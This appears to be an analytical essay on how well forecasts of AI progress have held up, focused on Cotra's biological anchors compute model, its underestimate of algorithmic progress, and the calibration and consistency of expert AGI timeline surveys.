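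The outcome falls at a similar point in the panel's forecast, which gave a 10% chance by 2027, although the panel's question was easier to satisfy because it also counted problems that AI substantially helped to solve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. Experts with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said the company was close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. Some also noted that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so their low figures for 2027 partly reflect the time it takes to award a prize. Todd, whose other forecasts were more bullish than most, gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

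### Which way the misses lean

Todd concludes that almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected, but AI scored 40% a year early and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

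A different selection of forecasts gives the opposite impression. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers some of the most prominent public predictions. Five had been settled by September 2026, and only one, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The other four overestimated AI, including predictions that it would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

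The form of these predictions explains part of the difference. Someone who predicts that AI will do something by 2025 can be wrong only by expecting it too soon, and the reverse holds for someone who predicts that it won't. The errors in a collection of bold promises will therefore be mostly optimistic, even if the forecasters were no more biased than anyone else. A median forecast doesn't have this problem, because the outcome can fall on either side of it.

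Scoring forecasts before their deadline favors finding them too low, because AI can pass a December forecast in August, but a forecast that is too high can't fail until December. Both of Todd's misses were forecasts that AI passed early, while at least two of the three hits concern the end of 2026 and could still turn into misses. By August, AI had managed three of Cotra's five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. If the forecasts were calibrated, we would expect four and one by December. Cotra judges that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but the August score can't show whether the December forecasts were too low.

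Even the forecasts that really were too low may share a single cause. Todd attributes many of them to an acceleration in AI progress in 2024, because forecasters in early 2025 did not know whether it was temporary. Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between the slower and the faster trend. That is a reasonable median, but a narrow range around it would miss whichever trend continued. The range needed to include both trends, just as Soll and colleagues' participants needed to allow for having chosen the wrong band. The apparent bias towards slow progress was therefore also a failure to make the ranges wide enough.

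Participants in the tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Shifting every technology forecast towards faster progress would have improved the participants' AI forecasts but made their climate forecasts worse.

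### Who forecasts, and what they forecast

AI Digest recruited its forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, while the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2047. The AI Digest group's fairly accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how well AI researchers in general would have done. The group's revenue forecast is more striking, because even these optimists expected only about half the actual revenue.

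The choice of questions matters at least as much. Forecasters like benchmarks because the results are clear and frequent, but clear results also help developers train AI. Cotra chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and acknowledges that this makes them disproportionately easy for AI. Progress in logistics and video, where success is harder to define, roughly matched the forecasts, while progress in mathematics was far ahead of them. A record made up mostly of mathematics and coding benchmarks will therefore make AI progress look more surprising than one that includes logistics tasks such as planning a wedding.

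The choice of questions can also make simple methods look better than they are. Over all 38 questions in the tournament, individual forecasters did worse than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The rules' success on those questions is no reason to expect them to work for AI over several decades.

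### From one year to several decades

Accurate short-range forecasters have so far disagreed about the distant future, so their record is not yet a reason to trust their AI timelines. The institute compared tournament participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, including risks from AI, and found correlations close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later.

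One reason is that people can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for artificial general intelligence was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree mainly about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards it, so next year's scores won't settle the question even if both of them predict the scores accurately.

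These comparisons test whose central estimates to believe. There is even less evidence on whether well-calibrated ranges for short-term forecasts lead to well-calibrated ranges for long-term ones. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range political and economic questions, and that there is limited evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates. A long-range model can also get several measurable trends right and still go wrong because of one other input, as Cotra's 2020 model did when it underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve.

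## Ranges for the computing power advanced AI would need

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), the landmark long-range AI forecast of the early 2020s, used quantities from biology to estimate the compute needed to train a transformative model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute. The range for the compute requirement spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude by Epoch AI's count. But the forecast used a single number for each of the growth rates that turned this requirement into a date, and one of those numbers was badly wrong.

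### From biology to a compute requirement

Three of the six anchors assume a model with roughly the processing power of the human brain and the structure of existing neural networks. Cotra put the brain's processing power at about 10^15 FLOP per second, drawing on estimates by Joe Carlsmith, and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much. The training compute is then:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per training example × number of examples

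The length of a training example, called the effective horizon, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that is learning to manage long projects. The number of examples depends on the model's size, which Cotra put at about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network. With a horizon of about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, and roughly 10^14 examples, the formula gives 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 10^14, or about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

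The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. Values from one second to 32 years seemed plausible, a span of more than nine orders of magnitude, so Cotra divided the range into short, medium and long horizons and treated each as a separate anchor. The average horizon depends heavily on how training examples are divided among skills. Suppose a fixed share goes to the quickest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next quickest, and so on. The average horizon is 4.4 years if that share is 20%, but 15 minutes if it is 80%.

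The other three anchors bring in other biological quantities:

- **Genome:** the model has the same processing power as in the three anchors above but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (about 750 million), and each training example lasts years.
- **Lifetime:** a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, because existing models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.
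- **Evolution:** animals' nervous systems performed about 10^25 FLOP per second, much of it in tiny worms called nematodes, for about 10^16 seconds. The total is 10^41.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Weight | Main sources of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | multiplier with a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | horizon from 1 second to 17 minutes |
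| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | parameter count, 3 orders of magnitude either way |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | horizon from 17 minutes to 12 days |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | horizon from days to 32 years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | multiplier with a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude |
| None of these | higher | 10% | not modelled |

The lifetime median is 10^28 rather than 10^27 because Cotra removed requirements that companies could already have met. The largest training run at the time used about 10^23 FLOP, and if that had been enough, somebody would probably have built a transformative model. Cotra therefore ruled out anything lower and reduced the probability of values up to 10^27, which cut about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The last row of the table strongly affects the late end of the timeline because Cotra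 assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if every anchor was too low. Cotra thought 25% would also be a defensible weight for that row.

### From a compute requirement to a date

Three trends determine when developers can afford the required compute. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives the main assumptions:

- **Spending:** the cost of the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output.
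- **Hardware:** the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
- **Algorithms:** the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every two to three years or so, up to a ceiling that depends on the anchor.

Multiplied together, the three rates imply that effective compute grows by a factor of 2.3 to 2.6 a year after 2025. The resulting timeline gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median is 2052, and its 80% range runs from 2031 to after 2100.

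All of that range's width came from uncertainty about how much computing power would be required. Brain computation, model size, horizon length and the amount of data needed all had distributions, but each growth rate and ceiling was a single value. Cotra also published conservative and aggressive versions with different inputs, but the main range did not include the chance that one of them was right. The scenarios in the US *Annual Energy Outlook* had a similar limitation.

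### What happened to the inputs

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the inputs with what had happened by February 2026. It draws on a 2025 report card in which John Crox checked a later model against Epoch AI's data.

Alexander judges that the assumptions about spending and hardware prices were close, which is impressive given how much spending grew. The model did not include the fact that training runs were getting longer, which also increased compute.

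The estimated starting level of hardware prices was less accurate than the estimated trend. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra revised the starting level in 2022 for three reasons. A newer chip was two to three times as powerful as the one in the original estimate, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together these corrections change the estimate by a factor of 6 to 14. At the growth rates discussed here, an error of that size shifts the date by only one to three years, because it happens once and doesn't compound as an error in a growth rate would.

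The large error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. According to Alexander, Cotra assumed a rate of about 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%, meaning that each unit of compute became three times as useful every year. Cotra had warned readers about this input, writing "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

The main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Cotra also had a summary by the researcher Paul Christiano of progress in six other areas of computing, where the halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months.

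| Estimate | Halving time | Growth per year | Gain over 20 years, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7 times | 4.5 |
| Six areas of computing | 13–36 months | 1.3–1.9 times | 2.0–5.6 |
| Cotra's input | 24–42 months | 1.2–1.4 times | 1.7–3.0 |
| Superforecasters in 2022, image recognition | 19 months | 1.5 times | 3.8 |
| Epoch AI, December 2022 | 9 months | 2.5 times | 8.0 |
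| Figure in Alexander's comparison | 7.6 months | 3.0 times | 9.5 |

Cotra assumed slower progress than the evidence showed, for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement before the total computing power it needed halved. These arguments were reasonable, but they made the estimate less accurate. Alexander attributes the error to measured progress differing by an order of magnitude depending on the task. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the possible gains, while much more improvement was still possible at the frontier.

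Using the measured range instead of the single value would not have been enough. If we treat 13 to 36 months as a 90% range and assume errors are normal on a log scale, a halving time of 7.6 months is 3.4 standard deviations from the middle. The available studies covered the wrong tasks, and the spread of their results did not reflect that error. The measurements of the speed of light that agreed on too low a value had the same problem. The newer figure of 3.0 could also be wrong, since it too depends on which tasks researchers measure.

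Cotra's ceilings on total algorithmic progress were also too low if the newer figure is right. They ranged from two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor, and the medium-horizon ceiling was three. At 3.0 times a year, algorithms gain three orders of magnitude in just over six years, so they would have reached that ceiling in 2026. Correcting the growth rate but keeping the ceiling would still give a date that was too late.

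### How much one growth rate matters

The largest model of 2020, GPT-3, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so reaching the middle of the requirement distribution meant crossing about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the wait is:

years = orders of magnitude to cross / log₁₀(growth per year)

Alexander states that Cotra and Davidson, who built the later model that Crox checked, expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Growth of 12 orders of magnitude would take 21.6 years at the slower rate and 11.7 years at the faster one.

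Growth of 3.6 times a year covers only 6.5 orders of magnitude in 11.7 years. A forecaster who used that rate would have got the right date only by setting the requirement 5.5 orders of magnitude too low. The error in growth is therefore as harmful as an error of that size in the requirement, which is larger than the 3.5 orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and medium-horizon medians.

The true error may be larger. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the actual yearly growth in physical compute, before any gain from algorithms, so using it for the expected total may be a mistake. Davidson's model originally had growth of about 2.5 times a year, close to the 2.3 to 2.6 that Cotra's own rates imply. Growth of 3.6 times a year from 2020 would cross twelve orders of magnitude by 2042, a decade before the model's median. Reaching twelve orders of magnitude at the median date takes average growth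 of about 2.4 times a year. If that was the expected rate, the error is equivalent to misjudging the requirement by about 7.6 orders of magnitude.

The next table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor's median, starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020.

| Anchor | Weight | Cumulative weight | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
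| Short horizon | 20% | 25% | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10% | 35% | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 65% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 80% | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10% | 90% | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, disagreement about the anchors matters much less. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude, a gap that takes 23 years to cross at growth of 3.6 times a year but fewer than 13 years at 10.7 times a year. Assuming too low a growth rate therefore makes the forecast dates too late and too far apart.

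The later dates in the last column are probably too early, because growth this fast is unlikely to last. Epoch AI found that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is more than enough to keep physical compute growing 3.6 times a year until then, but it could require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Spending cannot keep multiplying for long after that unless AI makes the economy much larger.

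### Giving growth a range

To see how much width the fixed growth rates removed, suppose a forecaster in 2020 had a best guess of 3.6 times a year, with a 90% range from 2 to 10.7. The top of that range was chosen with hindsight to match what happened. Suppose also that the gap to the requirement is either exactly 12 orders of magnitude or has a 90% range from 5 to 19, roughly the spread of the anchors. The table gives the wait in years, assuming that the gap is normally distributed and the growth rate, in orders of magnitude per year, is lognormally distributed.

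| | Gap of exactly 12 | Gap of 5 to 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth fixed at 3.6 times a year | 21.6 | 9 to 34 |
| Growth of 2 to 10.7 times a year | 12 to 40 | 7 to 47 |

When the gap is known, uncertainty about growth alone creates a range of 28 years. When the gap is also uncertain, adding uncertainty about growth widens the range from 25 years to 40. Most of the extra width is on the late side, as is usual for timelines.

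Treating growth as uncertain makes early dates only slightly more likely. The chance of a wait of 11.7 years or less rises from about 10% with fixed growth to about 15% with uncertain growth. It would have been about 50% if the forecaster had known that growth would be 10.7 times a year. Alexander notes that Cotra's model gave a chance of less than 10% to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026, and suggests that using distributions for growth might have helped. This calculation suggests that it would have helped only a little, because most of the error was in the centre of the growth estimate.

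A chance of faster growth can matter more if the forecaster treats it as a separate possibility. Suppose the forecaster gives an 80% chance that compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and a 20% chance that it grows by a factor of 10.7. For simplicity, suppose also that an anchor's full weight counts once compute reaches that anchor's median. By the end of 2031, compute has passed only the median of the lifetime anchor in the slow case, which has a weight of 5%. In the fast case, it has passed the medians of four anchors, with a combined weight of 65%. The chance of transformative AI by then is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 65%, or 17%, compared with 5% if growth is certain to be slow.

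Epoch AI has published projections that treat growth in physical compute as uncertain.

| Year | Central projection (FLOP) | Range | Width in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^25.9 | 10^25.3 to 10^26.1 | 0.8 |
| 2030 | 10^28.7 | 10^26.7 to 10^29.5 | 2.8 |
| 2040 | 10^32.4 | 10^29.3 to 10^34.7 | 5.4 |
| 2050 | 10^35.3 | 10^31.8 to 10^38.9 | 7.1 |
| 2060 | 10^38.1 | 10^34.4 to 10^42.5 | 8.1 |

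On these figures, the largest training run passes the medium-horizon median in about 2047, with a range of about 2040 to 2060. That range assumes that the requirement is exactly 3 × 10^34 FLOP and that algorithms don't improve further, so including uncertainty about either would widen it.

Putting ranges on the inputs helps only if those ranges are good. Hadshar ran superforecasters' forecasts from the 2022 tournament through Cotra's model. Their median forecasts implied transformative AI in about 2090. Setting hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress all at the fast ends of their 90% ranges brought the date forward only to about 2065, and setting them all at the slow ends moved it beyond 2100. If the three inputs were independent, all of them would be at least that fast only once in 8,000 cases, so a range starting in 2065 should have been more than wide enough.

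It excluded Cotra's median of about 2050, and some of the inputs proved wrong almost immediately. By 2023, the amount of compute a dollar could buy was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024, and the most expensive training run had already cost more than their median forecast of $35 million for 2024. They mostly started from current costs and added a modest increase, so they expected spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years. Cotra had instead asked how much a company could afford if it expected to build transformative AI. The superforecasters also forecast retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for bulk discounts, but that cannot explain such a large difference in expected spending.

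### Was the range too narrow, or was the method wrong?

If transformative AI arrived in 2030, the date would fall outside the model's 80% range but inside its 90% range. That would be only weak evidence that the timeline's range was too narrow. The growth rate is better evidence of overconfidence, because the model used a single value for it, with no range, and that value was far off.

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated the halving times for hardware prices and algorithms as fixed values instead of distributions that could change over time. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, although he had two more years of data. A forecaster can meet his objection by adjusting the width and centre of the inputs, without abandoning the anchors.

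The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers can eventually afford even the evolution anchor. Alexander replied that every forecast needs background assumptions, and that calculating a date from them is still useful. In Alexander's view, Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist had mentioned algorithmic progress as an example. A formal sensitivity analysis, which varies each input to see how far the answer moves, would probably have shown how much the forecast depended on the guess about algorithmic progress, but it would not have shown whether that guess was too high or too low.

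Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, rejected the method itself. He doubted that the anchors were related to the computing power AI would need, and he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he thought such estimates would keep putting AGI about 30 years away until just before it arrived.

Alexander answers that no such change has happened. Progress since 2020 has come mainly from more compute and better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. The closest thing to an exception came in about 2024, when developers began letting models use much more compute while answering a question. Alexander thinks this was too small to explain the error. But it did change how compute turns into ability, and Cotra's model measured only training compute.

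Another of Yudkowsky's arguments about dates holds even if he was wrong about new approaches. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find something faster. Transformative AI arrives by whichever route works first, so a model of one route gives dates that are too late. For example, if scaling and an independent new approach each have a 30% chance of succeeding by 2040, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. Cotra recognised this problem for distant dates but, according to Epoch AI, thought the model overstated the chances for near ones because it ignored obstacles such as regulation. The two omissions bias the forecast in opposite directions, and the size of each effect is a matter of judgement.

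Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms of the method but defends it as a way to set limits. In his view, training one huge model with 2020 methods is a brute-force approach, so the computing power it would take is a soft upper limit on what developers will need. This is a good reason to take the calculation seriously, but it also means readers should not treat its output as a calibrated range for when advanced AI will arrive.

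The requirement is much harder to test than growth. Epoch AI points out that models like this forecast human-level AI but no intermediate milestones, so nobody can check them against earlier progress. Alexander argues that METR's measurements already rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can do tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed for each training example. Cotra's report discusses the possibility that a model trained on short examples might still learn to do long tasks. AI's success at longer tasks could even be evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

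Alexander also observes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the result. That is true of the median, but the extreme anchors account for much of the range's width. The width shows that Cotra allowed for the right uncertainties only if those anchors are plausible, and in that case the average agrees with the medium anchor partly by luck.

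The evidence so far therefore supports using compute and algorithms to track AI progress, but counts against the growth rate Cotra chose. It does not show whether the anchors are right.

### How later models treat these inputs

Tom Davidson's 2023 model keeps the idea of a compute requirement but adds the effect of AI on AI research. It divides work into tasks and assumes that AI automates more of them as effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess is that automating every task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating the first 20%. In the model, algorithms and chips improve faster as AI takes over research tasks, and investment rises once companies see what AI can do. According to Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about three years, and adding this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

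The feedback also changes how errors combine. In Cotra's model, a lower requirement means less growth is needed but doesn't change the growth rate. In Davidson's model, it also makes growth speed up earlier, because AI starts helping with research sooner. A range calculated as if the requirement and the growth rate were independent would therefore understate the chance of very early dates.

Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025 and got a date of about 2030. Epoch AI's faster growth figures, to which Alexander attributes the change, account for only part of it. On their own, they moved the date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, after estimating that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. Crox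 acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data and thought anything from 1% to 10% was possible. The new date therefore depends partly on another uncertain compute requirement, though this one is based on the abilities of existing AI systems instead of on biology.

Crox gave three scenarios, with full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035 or 2036. The fast scenario combined aggressive values for several inputs, and the slow one conservative values. Crox did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, so, like the energy scenarios, they do not form a range with a known probability of containing the actual date.

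Other models still use the anchors. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Davidson's model and a later one called GATE both took their compute requirements from Cotra's method. The two models can therefore share an error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Epoch AI's interactive model replaces the anchors with a different estimate of the computing power required, called the Direct Approach. Users can change that estimate, along with investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, and see the probability of transformative AI in each year. They can easily find out which input matters most, but they still have to decide how uncertain each one is.

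## Timeline forecasts that cannot yet be scored

A compute model like Cotra's is usually only one input to a forecaster's timeline. Most forecasters adjust its result for whatever they think the model leaves out, then publish a range of dates. Nobody can score these ranges until the forecast event happens. But readers can already check whether different people's ranges are compatible, whether similar questions get similar answers, whether forecasters change their minds more than their ranges imply they should, and whether the ranges allow for the model being wrong.

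### Current ranges

The table shows four forecasts made in 2026. Toby Ord is a philosopher who writes about risks to humanity's future. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts, about 1,900 of them for this question. The last row comes from the expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
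| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80%: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80%: 3 to 100 years away, or 2029 to about 2126 |
| Metaculus | first "general AI system" | November 2030 | 50%: March 2028 to October 2036 |
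| Expert panel | AGI, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | 2050 | 50%: 2039 to 2065 |

Under the panel's demanding definition, an AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

In November 2026, some forecasts moved much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They also expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*,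 Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of one arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

These forecasts depend on different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind AI 2027, also assumes no large catastrophe, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, and no significant supply chain disruption. Almost all of these events would delay AI, so leaving them out makes a forecast too early as well as too narrow.

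Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI reaches some level before 2028 if nobody slows it down, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that. The overall chance is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. The assumption of no slowdown may matter more than usual for the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, because they published it alongside a call for a pause. If companies or governments do pause, the assumption will be false and nobody will be able to score the forecast.

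The panel's median of 2050 applies only if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the panel's conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median is in the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

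The statistics in older surveys obscure the same issue. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) fitted each researcher's answers with a curve that must eventually reach 100%. They point out that some respondents may think human-level AI will never arrive, a view that such a curve can't represent.

### Do the ranges overlap?

Kokotajlo's and Ord's 80% ranges overlap by more than 20 years, even though their medians are eight years apart. Ord found the same pattern in 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The three medians were very different, but the distributions had similar shapes and overlapped a lot. Since then, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's earlier.

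Such wide ranges can pass this test easily, because two of them could overlap even if both were badly centred. By Ord's reading, each of the leading estimates that Epoch AI compiled in 2023 had an 80% range at least 50 years wide.

The middle half of the Metaculus distribution ends in 2036, three years before the middle half of the expert panel's begins. This alone doesn't show that either is miscalibrated, because a calibrated 50% range misses half the time, and two forecasters whose ranges never overlap could each be right on half of the questions. The probabilities are harder to reconcile, since Metaculus users gave about a 75% chance by October 2036, while the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039. If two forecasters disagreed this much on many similar questions, the outcomes could not match both sets of probabilities.

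Part of the gap must come from different definitions. Metaculus asks about a system that passes a fixed set of tests, while the panel's definition of AGI requires a system to be affordable and to convince most of the panel. A system could pass the tests years before it met that definition. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, since Murphy and colleagues report that panellists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

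The November forecast conflicts with the panel's more sharply, because the milestones are similar. Lifland and colleagues gave at least a 35% chance of reaching theirs before 2028, while the panel's answers imply no more than about 20% by 2039. The panel answered six months earlier, before METR's report, and some of its members have probably changed their minds since. But a calibrated forecaster should rarely need to revise a forecast that much in six months.

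AI researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far their view of AI timelines differed from a typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot", yet forecasts in the same survey varied widely. Researchers who think that most of their colleagues agree with them have less reason to widen their ranges.

### Similar questions, different answers

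Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
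|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The median forecasts for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart in the 2023 survey and more than 60 years apart in the 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about specific jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some people may also have answered the occupations question by forecasting when companies would replace workers, despite instructions not to.

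The wording of the question also changes the forecast, even for the same milestone. Half the respondents gave the chance that machines would do every task within 10, 20 and 50 years, while the other half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The median forecast was 34 years away for the group given fixed years and 17 for the group given fixed probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019, with fixed probabilities producing timelines 57% shorter. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues average the results from both.

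We can estimate how much this inconsistency should widen the uncertainty ranges. Counting from 2023, the medians for tasks and occupations are 24 and 93 years away, a factor of almost four. If neither question deserves more trust, the best median is about 47 years away, or 2070. If the wait is roughly normal on a log scale, allowing for the wording widens the pooled forecast for tasks by only about a tenth, because it is already very wide. A single forecaster whose 80% range runs from half to twice their median wait would need to widen it by about 60%.

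A forecaster who has spent months on a timeline is probably less affected by a question's wording than someone filling in a survey. But Grace's respondents were specialists too, and if small changes in a question can double the wait they report, many of them probably don't have a firm view of how long it will be.

Newer surveys have also had wording problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* summarised the expert panel's first results. One question described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match. The institute at first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, and corrected this after readers objected. The question could also be answered in two ways. A panellist might be 70% sure of slow progress and expect the panel to agree afterwards about what happened. That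 panellist could answer 70%, the average share of the panel they expect to choose slow progress, or 100%, the most likely share.

The panel's 2026 question about AGI avoids that ambiguity because panellists are asked directly for a probability and a year. But it still depends on what panellists will agree about, so the forecast date includes the time it takes to persuade them.

Vague milestones have a similar effect on individual forecasts. Ord's readers objected that his definition covers several events that could be years apart. For example, AI might double the pace of technological progress well before it could take over the world. Ord accepted this but thought precise definitions had a worse problem, because a forecast of when AI can do 99% of remote jobs depends heavily on how hard the last few jobs are to automate, which matters little to anyone planning for advanced AI.

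### Changes of mind

A forecaster who is calibrated should change their mind only as much as their uncertainty allows. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this idea into a test. For an event with probability p, they define:

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

movement = the sum of the squared changes in p

Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and falls to zero when the forecaster becomes certain. If a forecaster uses new information correctly, on average movement equals the fall in uncertainty. Too much movement suggests the forecaster was overconfident to begin with or is overreacting to news.

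The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that in 2021 Lifland, for example, gave roughly a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. In July 2022, after AI did unexpectedly well on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, Lifland raised this to about 20%. The movement, which is the squared change in probability, was 0.01, but the uncertainty, which is the probability multiplied by one minus itself, rose from 0.09 to 0.16.

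This doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster failed the test. Suppose that in 2021 good and bad benchmark results were equally likely, and that bad results would have lowered the probability to zero. Uncertainty would have ended at 0.16 after good results or 0 after bad ones, an average of 0.08. The expected fall in uncertainty is 0.01, which equals the movement. A single forecaster's history shows only the news that arrived, so it can't show whether the two are equal on average. Testing that requires many forecasts of separate events.

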